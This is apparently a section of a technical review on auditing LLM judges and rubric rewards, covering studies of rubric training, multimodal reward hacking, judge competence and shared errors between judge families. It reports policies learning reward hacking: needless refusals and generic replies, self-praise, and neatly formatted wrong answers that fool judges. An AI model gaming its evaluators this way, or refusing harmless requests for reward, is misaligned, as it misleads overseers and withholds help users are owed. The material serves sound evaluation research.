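Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt for the judges without a rubric still told them to score conciseness and relevance. It also said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Part of these judges' preference for the original model therefore came from the instructions.

The fall in factual correctness needs the same caution because the scale counted false claims, with one or two earning a 5 and five or more earning a 1. An answer with twice as many claims and the same error rate would therefore score lower. The trained model's longer answers did contain more false claims, but they also contained more correct information. On the same questions, meeting more inclusion criteria was almost uncorrelated with the share of claims that were false (−0.008).

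*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how far these preferences can differ. It trained small Qwen3 models with rubrics in four fields, then had two judges, given no rubric, compare them with the untrained model. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
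| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The two judges reached almost exactly opposite results on science. A developer who used only one of them would have concluded with confidence that training had helped or that it had done harm, depending on which one. But both judges preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing.

For medicine, the experiment also included HealthBench criteria that physicians wrote and that were kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model's score on these criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0, while its score on the criteria for individual questions rose from 26.6 to 32.1. An LLM judge applied both sets, so the scores are not a physician's verdict on the answers, but the drop on explicit, human-written criteria supports the preference for the untrained model. Cutting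 the answers by 42% left the lower score unchanged, so the judge was not simply penalising length.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also offers an alternative to the omission explanation. A rubric that adds up points lets a model make up for missing the most important requirement by meeting several easy ones. In an invented example, answers about a baby's fever are graded on five equally weighted criteria: urgent care, warning signs, where to go, fluids and how to take a temperature. An answer that meets only the first three scores 0.60, less than the 0.80 for an answer that leaves out urgent care but meets the other four.

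Now suppose the first three criteria form one group and the last two another, and a group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The first answer still scores 0.60, but the second drops to 0.40. When the experimenters grouped the existing criteria this way without rewording them, they recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Their full method also gave each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained with it scored 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1, so the way points are combined explains only part of the loss.

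Judges without a rubric also overlook some flaws. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), three Claude models gave free-form verdicts on reports, and each passed between 75% and 100% of the reports that had missed a finding. They graded one report at a time, and an omission may be easier to notice when a judge can compare the report with a more complete one. Even so, a judge that overlooks omissions will undervalue completeness, the only quality on which Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model improved.

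Such judges can also miss reward hacking when it produces answers they rate highly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a model trained with a reward designed to favour self-praise. The model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers, barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.5. The experimenters suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shared some of the preferences the model had learned to satisfy.

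A judge's biases could even produce the diverging curves that Yang and colleagues observed. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes. For example, a judge biased against long answers would give lower scores as training made the answers longer. This explanation is less likely because, late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

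Human judges reached a more favourable verdict on a model trained to write research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals. The training took two precautions. It penalised plans over a strict length limit, and it gave credit for a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, including having no overlooked flaws and being efficient in cost and effort. The experiment shows that training on a rubric need not produce work that experts like less, though it doesn't show which precaution mattered.

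A sensible approach for an audit is to run the judge both with and without the rubric and investigate if its verdict reverses. Reading the disputed answers can show whether the rubric omits a serious fault or the judge merely favors a shorter answer.

### Re-grading answers about images

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a larger model to compare models' answers before and after reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to respond to an image and a question, answering harmless requests and refusing dangerous ones. They first trained each model on example answers to produce the baseline, then used reinforcement learning with a reward calculated by fixed rules.

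The simplest reward depended on whether the policy refused. Refusing a dangerous request earned 3 points and answering it lost 3. Answering a harmless request earned 1.5 points and refusing it lost 1.5. If p is the probability that a request is dangerous, the expected reward is 4.5p − 1.5 for refusing and 1.5 − 4.5p for answering, so it is higher for refusing whenever p is above one-third. The reward also deducted 0.01 points per word, which further favored short refusals.

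The auditing judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, supplied four measures:

- The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained policy's answers that the judge labels as hacking, such as a needless refusal or a generic reply.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share among answers that earn a higher reward than the baseline's answer.
- The reward–oracle gap is the average change in the judge's score, on a scale from 0 to 10.
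- The worse rate is the share of answers that score lower than the baseline's.

Suppose the judge labels 40 of 100 answers as hacking, so the reward hacking rate is 40%. The reward has risen on 50 of the 100 answers, and 25 of those 50 are labelled as hacking, so the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%. This is higher than 40%, which means the reward rose more often on hacking answers than on the others.

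Yao and colleagues found this pattern in several runs and concluded that training was creating new failures. The measure alone doesn't establish that, because the baseline may also have answered the same question badly. The worse rate is more direct evidence because it compares the trained model's answer with the baseline's.

The table gives the reward hacking rate on requests that were clearly harmless or dangerous. The second reward also gave points for using words from a reference answer. The third added points for mentioning things in the image and deducted points for words found in neither the reference nor a list of the image's contents.

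| Model size | Refusal only | With reference answer | With image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, but size did not make up for a poor reward. With the refusal-only reward, the largest model's answers were worse than the baseline's in 54.9% of cases, and the average score fell by 0.64 points. Adding the reference answer to the reward cut that share to 26.4% and turned the average change into a gain of 0.22 points. Looking only at the average would have hidden the answers that still got worse. Requests on the border between harmless and dangerous raised the smallest model's hacking rate with the refusal-only reward from 42.6% to 48.1%.

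The image keywords made hacking slightly more common at every size, probably because a policy can name objects in a picture without using them to answer the question. On a separate set of chart questions, Yao and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-235B check the visual evidence instead, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. But this changed the task as well as the checking method, and it put the judge model in the training loop, so the judge's grades for the chart answers were no longer an independent audit.

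The comparisons were not blind, because the prompt labelled each answer with its stage of training and always put the baseline's answer first. The judge was also given a reference answer and the request's risk label, which should have helped it recognise needless refusals. The stage labels and fixed order could have raised or lowered the share of answers judged worse than the baseline's for every reward, so the differences between rewards are more reliable than the shares themselves. The judge belongs to the same model family as the policies, and there was no large-scale human check.

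The chart questions had known answers, so they also provided evidence that didn't depend on the judge's grades. When Yao and colleagues rewarded only the format of the answers, the reward rose to 4.7 times its starting level, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting level.

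## Does a more capable judge make a better auditor?

A more capable judge tends to be a better auditor when it has to work out the right answer for itself. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, for example, the strong verifier gave much less undeserved credit than the weak one. But a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it will grade a particular task, and a weaker judge can outperform a stronger one if only the weaker judge has the right evidence.

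Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, offer a simple model of reference-free judging. In this model, the judge must work out its own answer and accepts the agent's if the two match, so its ability to grade depends on its ability to solve the task. They call such a judge a latent solver because its reply need not show the solving.

### The latent-solver model

Let c be the judge's competence, meaning the probability that its own answer is correct, and let k be the number of possible answers. The model assumes that the judge answers independently of the agent, and that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong options.

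If the agent is right, the judge accepts whenever it is also right, so its TPR is c. If the agent is wrong, the judge accepts only if it picks the same wrong answer. The judge errs with probability 1 − c and, when it errs, picks that answer with probability 1/(k − 1), so its FPR is (1 − c)/(k − 1).

Chen and colleagues measure how well a judge separates right from wrong with the AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. A judge that only accepts or rejects gets the order right when it accepts the correct answer and rejects the wrong one, and it ties when it treats them alike. Adding the chance of a win to half the chance of a tie gives ½(1 + TPR − FPR), so

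AUC = ½(1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)).

The table works this out for questions with four options.

| Competence | The judge's wrong answers | TPR | FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Spread evenly | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | Spread evenly | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | Always match the agent's | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | Always match the agent's | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A judge with a competence of 0.25 does no better than picking an option at random, so its grades are useless. In general, the judge's competence, c, has to be above 1/k for its grades to be of any use. That isn't enough if the judge and the agent make the same mistakes. In the last row, the judge solves 40% of the questions, well above chance, but tends to score wrong answers above correct ones. Random noise in the scores also pulls the AUC towards 0.5, so Chen and colleagues treat the formula as an upper limit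 rather than a prediction.

Judges often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three LLM judges with a cheaper grading model on HealthBench. On the 92 items that the cheaper model got wrong, 55.8% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its mistake, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

Free-text answers rarely match by chance because there are so many ways to be wrong. The FPR of a judge with independent errors therefore approaches zero, and its AUC approaches (1 + c)/2, where c is the judge's competence. For a competence of 0.60, that limit is 0.80.

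### Mixing easy and hard questions

A judge can get a high AUC without reading the answers. Suppose an agent answers an easy question ten times and gets it right nine times, and answers a hard question ten times and gets it right once. The judge gives every answer to the easy question 8 out of 10 and every answer to the hard one 3 out of 10. Pairing each of the ten correct answers with each of the ten wrong ones gives 100 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 81 pairs, lower in 1, and the same in 18. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.90.

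Comparing only answers to the same question removes this effect. Every pair is then a tie, and the AUC falls to 0.50. A pairwise audit also removes the effect, because both versions of the agent work on the same task.

Landesberg found a similar gap when comparing cheap judges with a stronger one, GPT-5.2. GPT-5-mini's scores correlated at 0.84 with GPT-5.2's across all prompts, but at only 0.54 among answers to the same prompt. For GPT-4.1-nano, which is even cheaper, the figures were 0.49 and 0.29. Capability clearly helped, although the comparison measured agreement with GPT-5.2, not with people.

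The questions that matter in an audit are also harder than average. If both versions of an agent answer correctly, there is no difference in correctness for a judge to detect, so the judge needs to be competent on the questions that only one version answers correctly. These may become harder as the agent improves, so a judge that was good enough for the first audit may not be good enough for a later one.

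### Testing a judge without giving it control

Chen and colleagues tested judges on the outputs of a real improvement loop run by SkillOpt, a program that revises an agent's written skills. The agent ran on Claude Haiku. A verifier with the correct answers decided which revisions to keep, while Claude Sonnet graded the agent's answers without seeing the correct ones. Sonnet's scores had no effect on the loop, so the team calls this a non-intervening probe. Letting Sonnet choose the revisions would have mixed its ordinary grading errors with the effects of selecting revisions by its scores.

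The tasks were research mathematics questions with five options, factual questions with free-text answers, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The team measured each judge's competence by having it answer the questions itself. The limit in the table is the AUC the formula gives for that competence.

| Task and judge | Competence | Limit | AUC within questions | AUC across all answers |
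|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 | 0.457 |
| Factual questions, Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Factual questions, Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 | not given |
| GPQA-Diamond, Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | not available | 0.735 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | not available | 0.794 |

Sonnet was useless as a judge of research mathematics but reasonably good on factual questions, though about 0.12 of its apparent AUC on the factual questions came from differences in difficulty between questions. The agent answered each GPQA question only once, so there were no answers to the same question to compare. This may explain why Haiku exceeded its limit on GPQA. Reading the agent's reasoning may also have helped Haiku solve questions it couldn't solve alone.

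Haiku answered more of the factual questions correctly than Sonnet did, but was worse at judging the agent's answers to them. One possible reason is that the agent was also Haiku. The Haiku judge's AUC of 0.634 almost equals its competence, as the formula predicts for free text if all the judge's mistakes match the agent's. Noisy scores could produce the same AUC, so this doesn't establish how many mistakes the judge and agent shared.

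Chen and colleagues also tested four judges from other developers. DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 73% of the GPQA questions and had an AUC of 0.76. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters solved 26–42%, above the 25% expected from guessing, but their AUCs of 0.47–0.55 were close to the 0.5 expected from random grading. On mathematics, V4-flash solved only 8% and its AUC fell to 0.31. On factual questions, it solved 80% and Qwen-7B solved 33%, yet their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.77. These AUCs were calculated over all answers together, and Qwen-7B's AUC is above its limit of about 0.67, so differences in question difficulty probably raised it.

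A published benchmark score can greatly overstate a judge's competence. Sonnet answered 84.0% of GPQA-Diamond correctly, excluding questions on which it ran out of tokens before answering. Counting those as failures lowers the score to 62.6%. On newer questions in the same subjects, which it was less likely to have seen in training, Sonnet scored 54.7%, though those questions may also have been harder. With four options, a competence of 0.84 gives a limit of 0.89, and a competence of 0.547 gives a limit of 0.70.

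### Letting the judge decide

Chen and colleagues then ran the loop with different ways of deciding which revisions to keep. A judge passed their screen if its within-question AUC exceeded 0.5 by more than the margin of error. A false accept means the loop kept a revision that made the agent worse, and a false reject means it discarded one that made the agent better.

| Task | What decided | Judge's AUC | Final score | False accepts | False rejects |
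|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Verifier | – | 0.908 | 0% | 0% |
| | Judge that passed | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0% | 44% |
| | Judge that failed | 0.620 | 0.842 | 33% | 33% |
| | Random choice | – | 0.875 | 33% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | – | 0.363 | 0% | 0% |
| | Judge that failed | 0.425 | 0.238 | 50% | 50% |
| | Random choice | – | 0.350 | 25% | 25% |

The judge that passed never approved a harmful revision, but it rejected so many good ones that the agent finished no better than with random choices. On mathematics, the failing judge did worse than random. The factual results average three runs and the mathematics results two, so they are weak evidence about the size of any effect. They suggest that the screen can warn of harmful approvals, but not that a passing judge will pick the best agent. They also don't show whether it would keep working over a long optimisation.

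### Evidence in place of capability

The latent-solver model covers tasks with a single correct answer, where the judge has no rubric or outside evidence. Many audits don't fit that description. A judge may be able to find a wrong unit or one invalid step in a proof without solving the whole problem.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives a general reason why checking can be easier than solving: a solver must search among many possible answers, while a checker has only one to examine. For creative work, however, the check is only a rough judgement of quality. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checks that are accurate, need few resources and are hard to game exist only where formal rules determine the result, as in computer-checked proofs, program execution and games.

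Checking a fact may be no easier than recalling it, because a model that doesn't know a date can't easily recognise the right one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an experiment in which Qwen-2 was no better at checking answers to factual questions than at producing them, and other work in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them. It doesn't conclude from these cases that checking facts is never easier.

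A judge that has a reference answer doesn't need to solve the problem itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 160 business and finance questions written by professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Human experts marked 1,200 answers from six models, and the study measured how often LLM judges agreed with them. The table gives Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) for cases where the judge compared a correct answer with a wrong one.

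| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

This fits the latent-solver model well. GPT-4o judged well on questions it could answer and poorly on the rest, and it did even worse when its own wrong answer was used as the reference. A human reference restored most of the lost agreement. When the judges graded one answer at a time, Qwen with a human reference had kappas of 0.54 on questions it could answer and 0.56 on the others. GPT-4o without a reference had 0.46 and 0.16, so the much smaller model was the better judge when it had a reference and GPT-4o did not. Newer models can answer more of the questions, but the same problem can return wherever the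 questions are too hard for them.

The reference has to be right. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of MT-Bench's 40 reference answers, which GPT-4 had written, were wrong or badly reasoned. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' kappa averaged 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports the same problem in marking physics answers. Models given a false solution sometimes awarded almost no marks to a correct answer because it differed from that solution.

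### What the judge needs to see

When a system answers from documents, giving the judge those documents can matter more than which judge is used. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that was asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost. A judge that was given only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it found a price range in one of them and flagged the error.

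Kumar and colleagues tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims checked against sources, the best judge without access to the source had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, while the worst judge with access had 0.775. These scores correspond to discrimination of about 0.17 and 0.55.

Given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors it found by 2 to 5 percentage points. Telling the judge which requirements the answer had to meet removed an average of 3.59 false complaints per error-free answer, and requiring it to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint also helped.

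A reference answer is less useful when many answers are acceptable. In news summarisation, giving the judge the article raised its precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge may treat a harmless difference from the reference as a mistake.

Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho, and their results come from a single preprint. They wrote down 83 specific predictions in advance and tested 81 of them, but only 32 of those met their targets. The large benefit of seeing the source is much better supported than the theory they used to predict its details.

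### Judges weaker than the agent

A weak judge may also do better if another model looks for mistakes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. The judges were worse at these tasks than the models they graded. In the baseline, the judge read the stronger model's answer and its defence of that answer. In a debate, the judge also read arguments from a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer.

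The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1.

| Stronger model (share solved) | Judge (share solved) | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

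The first three pairs worked on code and the last two on logic. With a simpler prompt, the first pair gained 7.3 points. In the three pairs that improved, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while it rejected about as many correct answers as before. Gemini 3 Flash improved as much as solvers that were far stronger, so the judge's solving ability did not determine whether a critic helped.

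Improvement seemed to depend on whether the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and whether the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did much less of its own checking after seeing the critic's opinion. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs. The experiment also does not show that critics help with essays or research plans.

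Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so an auditor can ask for a single independent critique instead of running a full debate. A critique such as "this program fails on an empty list" is especially useful because the judge or an automated test can check it.

### When no stronger model exists

A developer working with the most capable model available can still make the audit stronger than the evaluator. The developer can start by adding a tool that settles part of the question, such as a set of new tests for code, so that the judge only has to assess the rest.

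For questions with one right answer, verified references are worth the effort. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, professionals needed about an hour to write, clean and verify each question and its answer. Checking a model's answer may take less time than writing one. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.61 with its verified answers as references, compared with 0.69 with human references and 0.46 with no references.

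More time may help a judge that often runs out before reaching a conclusion. In Chen and colleagues' tests, V4-flash was right on 94.8% of the GPQA questions it finished but only 73.0% of all the GPQA questions. More time would not necessarily close that gap, because the unfinished questions were probably among the hardest.

Answers to narrower questions are easier to support with evidence. The auditor can extract the claims from a long report and ask whether a particular passage supports each one, rather than whether the whole report is accurate. This may not require a language model. Kumar and colleagues used a small model that only checks whether one text follows from another. On answers based on retrieved passages, it found 92.7% of errors, compared with 91.5% for an LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It did little better than chance on summaries, which paraphrase their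 sources more freely. Checking claims one by one also misses whatever the report leaves out, so the auditor needs to ask about omissions separately.

Adding more judges is less promising. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found a second level of judges largely ineffective. Worked examples and other guidance improved most larger judges, but most small ones could not use them. Li et al. (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, found that on free-form text, panels of cheaper models agreed with careful developers less than panels of frontier models did.

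Before the audit, the developer can test the full audit setup on an anchor that has several correct and several wrong answers to each question. The judge should have the same tools, sources and time as in the audit. If it can't tell correct answers from wrong ones on some kind of task, human experts should judge those tasks instead.

Experts are also an imperfect standard. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, all three annotators gave the same clear verdict on only 54% of answers, even with a reference solution, and 14% were too ambiguous to use. The developer should have at least two experts independently judge each disputed pair, and should count the pair as undecided if the experts can't agree.

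## Can judges from different model families accept the same wrong answers?

Judges from different model families often accept the same wrong answers, and training an agent against one judge can produce errors that mislead the others too. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) showed this with school mathematics problems, where a program could check every answer.

### The hidden-anchor audit

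Zhou trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on its own verdicts. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems from GSM8K and graded them without seeing the correct answers. Training then made answers like the accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely.

The hidden anchor was the set of correct answers to 1,319 other problems. A program compared the model's final answers with them and counted only exact matches. Neither the model nor the judge saw the anchor, and it did not influence training.

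Before training, the judge accepted 71.6% of the model's answers, although only 20.9% were correct. After training, it accepted 93.8%, and 20.2% were correct. The post-training figures are averages of three runs with similar results.

In a control experiment, the same training method used exact matches instead of the judge's verdicts to choose the preferred answers. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one point. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval rather than from the training method.

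Longer answers don't explain the result, because the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter on average after training. These answers were neatly laid out but had faulty arithmetic.

### Re-grading with other judges

Zhou then gave the same answers to judges that had played no part in training. The table covers one of the three runs.

| Judge | FPR before training | FPR after | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
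|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 0.651 | 0.906 | 0.313 | 0.059 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 | 0.270 | 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 | 0.207 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.833 | 0.360 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 | 0.377 | 0.165 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training. Qwen3-14B is more than three times the size of the original judge, but its FPR still rose by about 20 points. Llama's rose by only 9 points, so its different origin may have given it some protection. But Llama also accepted fewer correct answers. After training, it accepted 65% of them and 57% of the wrong ones, which makes it almost useless as an auditor here.

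### A panel of three

Zhou tested a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma that accepted an answer only if all three did, so any one judge could reject a wrong answer that the others missed. If the judges made their errors independently, the panel's false positive rate (FPR) would be the product of their separate rates.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 0.651 × 0.480 × 0.764 = 0.24 | 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 0.47 |
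| Observed | 0.438 | 0.552 |
| Llama alone | 0.480 | 0.568 |

After training, all three judges accepted 581 of the same wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent. This excess fell from 20 percentage points before training to 8 afterwards. The panel got worse mainly because each judge accepted more wrong answers, not because their errors overlapped more.

The panel added little, as the last row shows. Before training, Qwen3-4B and Gemma together caught only about 9% of the wrong answers that Llama would have accepted, and after training they caught about 3%. These figures come from the most favourable of the three runs. On average across the runs, the panel's FPR rose from 0.436 to 0.651.

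Using the panel as the reward did not help either. When Zhou trained the model to satisfy all three judges, the panel's FPR rose from 0.41 to 0.73 on a smaller set of 128 problems, while accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%.

### Why a different voting rule doesn't solve the problem

Zhou explains these results by a sense of plausibility that the judges share. Let s measure how plausible a wrong answer looks, and let qᵢ(s) be the probability that judge i accepts it. The argument assumes that a more plausible answer is at least as likely to win each judge's approval. It also assumes that the judges decide independently among answers of equal plausibility. Under these assumptions, the FPR of a panel that must be unanimous is

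average of q₁(s)q₂(s)q₃(s) ≥ FPR₁ × FPR₂ × FPR₃.

Suppose half of an agent's wrong answers look plausible and half don't. Each judge accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 30% of the others, so each has an FPR of 0.60. If the judges' errors were independent, the panel's FPR would be 0.6³, or 0.22. The actual figure is the average of 0.9³ and 0.3³, which is 0.38. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the panel's FPR rises to 0.73.

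A majority vote does worse, with an FPR that rises from 0.59 to 0.97 in this example. The same problem affects any rule under which an extra vote to accept can never turn the panel's acceptance into a rejection, including weighted votes with positive weights. Under such a rule, making wrong answers more plausible can't lower the panel's FPR. If they become so plausible that every judge is almost certain to accept them, the panel is too.

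The assumption that the judges decide independently at a given level of plausibility favours the unanimous panel, since any further overlap in their errors would raise its FPR. The assumption that they share one scale of plausibility is more doubtful. If one judge finds an answer implausible that the others find convincing, a unanimous panel can still reject it. Llama still rejected 43% of the wrong answers after training, so the experiment did not reach the extreme where all judges accept almost everything.

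### Committing to an answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem before scoring, and to reject the answer when uncertain, left its FPR at 0.719. The FPR fell to 0.012 under a commit-first rule, which required the judge to write down its own answer before using the agent's and to accept the agent's answer only if the two matched. The agent's answer was visible in the prompt throughout. The test covered 128 problems, so 0.012 represents accepting a single wrong answer. The rule also raised a Llama judge's discrimination from 0.08 to 0.91.

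Having the judge solve the problem before seeing the agent's answer worked equally well on the full test set. Qwen3-4B then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones, both before and after the agent's training. The judge could already solve these problems, but seeing a finished answer first had caused it to make mistakes.

The method works because a persuasive explanation is no longer enough to get an answer accepted. If the judge calculates 42 and the agent says 48, the judge rejects the answer however well the agent explains it. The judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake as the agent.

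This gives a limit on the FPR. Let c be the probability that the judge solves a problem correctly, measured on the problems that the agent got wrong. To accept a wrong answer, the judge must produce that same wrong answer, so it must itself be wrong. The probability of this can't exceed its total error rate:

FPR ≤ 1 − c.

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, which gives a limit of 0.07. The latent-solver formula assumed that a judge's errors were spread evenly over the wrong answers, but this limit holds even if the judge and the agent always make the same mistakes. It requires the judge to reach its answer without being influenced by the agent's and to accept only exact matches.

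The limit also tests whether a judge is independent. The FPR was 0.719, about ten times the limit, for the judge that was merely told to solve the problem first. That judge must have either let the agent's answer influence its own or not followed the procedure.

Zhou also repeated the training with rewards from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the agent's answer. In three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so its true FPR was probably below 1%. These rewards prevented the inflation, but the agent's accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.

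Some of the benefit may come from letting the judge reason at greater length. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as the agent, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problems could write up to 2,048. A fairer comparison would give both judges the same limit.

### How far do these results carry?

The experiments come from a single preprint and used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The main experiment also turned off the agent's step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers for training to make more convincing. If a is the agent's accuracy, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the truth is

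(1 − a) × FPR − a × (1 − TPR),

so it can never exceed 1 − a. In the main experiment, the limit was 0.79 and the gap reached 0.74. When the same model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap was only 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions on which the model was right 89% of the time, there was no inflation at all.

The effect is also less predictable than the main experiment suggests. With Gemma as the agent, the judge's acceptance rate rose sharply in three of five runs and did not change significantly in the other two.

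Judges also shared errors when Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write programs with its reasoning on. Before any training, three judges from two families unanimously accepted 16.4% of the wrong programs, about 2.4 times the share expected if their errors were independent. Choosing the program the judge rated highest out of 16 raised the gap between the judge's approval and actual correctness from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

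Having the judge commit to its own answer first helped less for programs than for arithmetic. It reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B as the judge, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 with Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. A judge that can't do the task gains nothing from attempting it first. Correct programs can also differ from each other, so the judge can't require an exact match with its own solution, and the limit of 1 − c no longer applies.

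### What could a judge commit to for a report or a design?

Few agents produce a single number. Zhou leaves the judging of longer work to future research, but suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests. No experiment of this kind has yet shown how much protection that would give.

Some parts of a report do have checkable answers. Suppose an agent recommends that a city buy electric buses because they would save 4 million dollars over ten years. An auditor can give the judge the city's data and ask it to calculate the saving before showing it the report. If the judge gets 1 million, someone needs to find out why the figures differ. This step is close to Zhou's method, except that it allows for rounding.

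The recommendation itself has no such answer. The judge could read the question and the sources, then list the facts a sound report must cover, such as the cost of charging stations and the life of the batteries. It would then check the report for each one. In a pairwise audit, the judge should write one list before seeing either output and use it for both.

When an agent is asked for a design, the judge should write requirements and tests before seeing the agent's work, rather than a complete solution of its own. A judge that has already designed its own database may reject a better one for being different. It could instead require the database to keep working when one server fails and to handle a certain number of orders per second. A program can then test both requirements.

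These lists don't provide the guarantee that exact matching does, because the judge still has to decide whether a paragraph deals with battery life adequately. It may give credit for a vague mention, as Mahmoud and colleagues' verifiers did, or leave something important off the list. The developer can measure the benefit of the commitment by planting known errors in some reports and comparing the judge's false positive rate with and without it.

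### How often do models share errors?

Other studies find that models from different companies share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among three wrong options would match one-third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for whether they shared a developer. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so similarities in how developers build models don't explain all of the excess over one-third.

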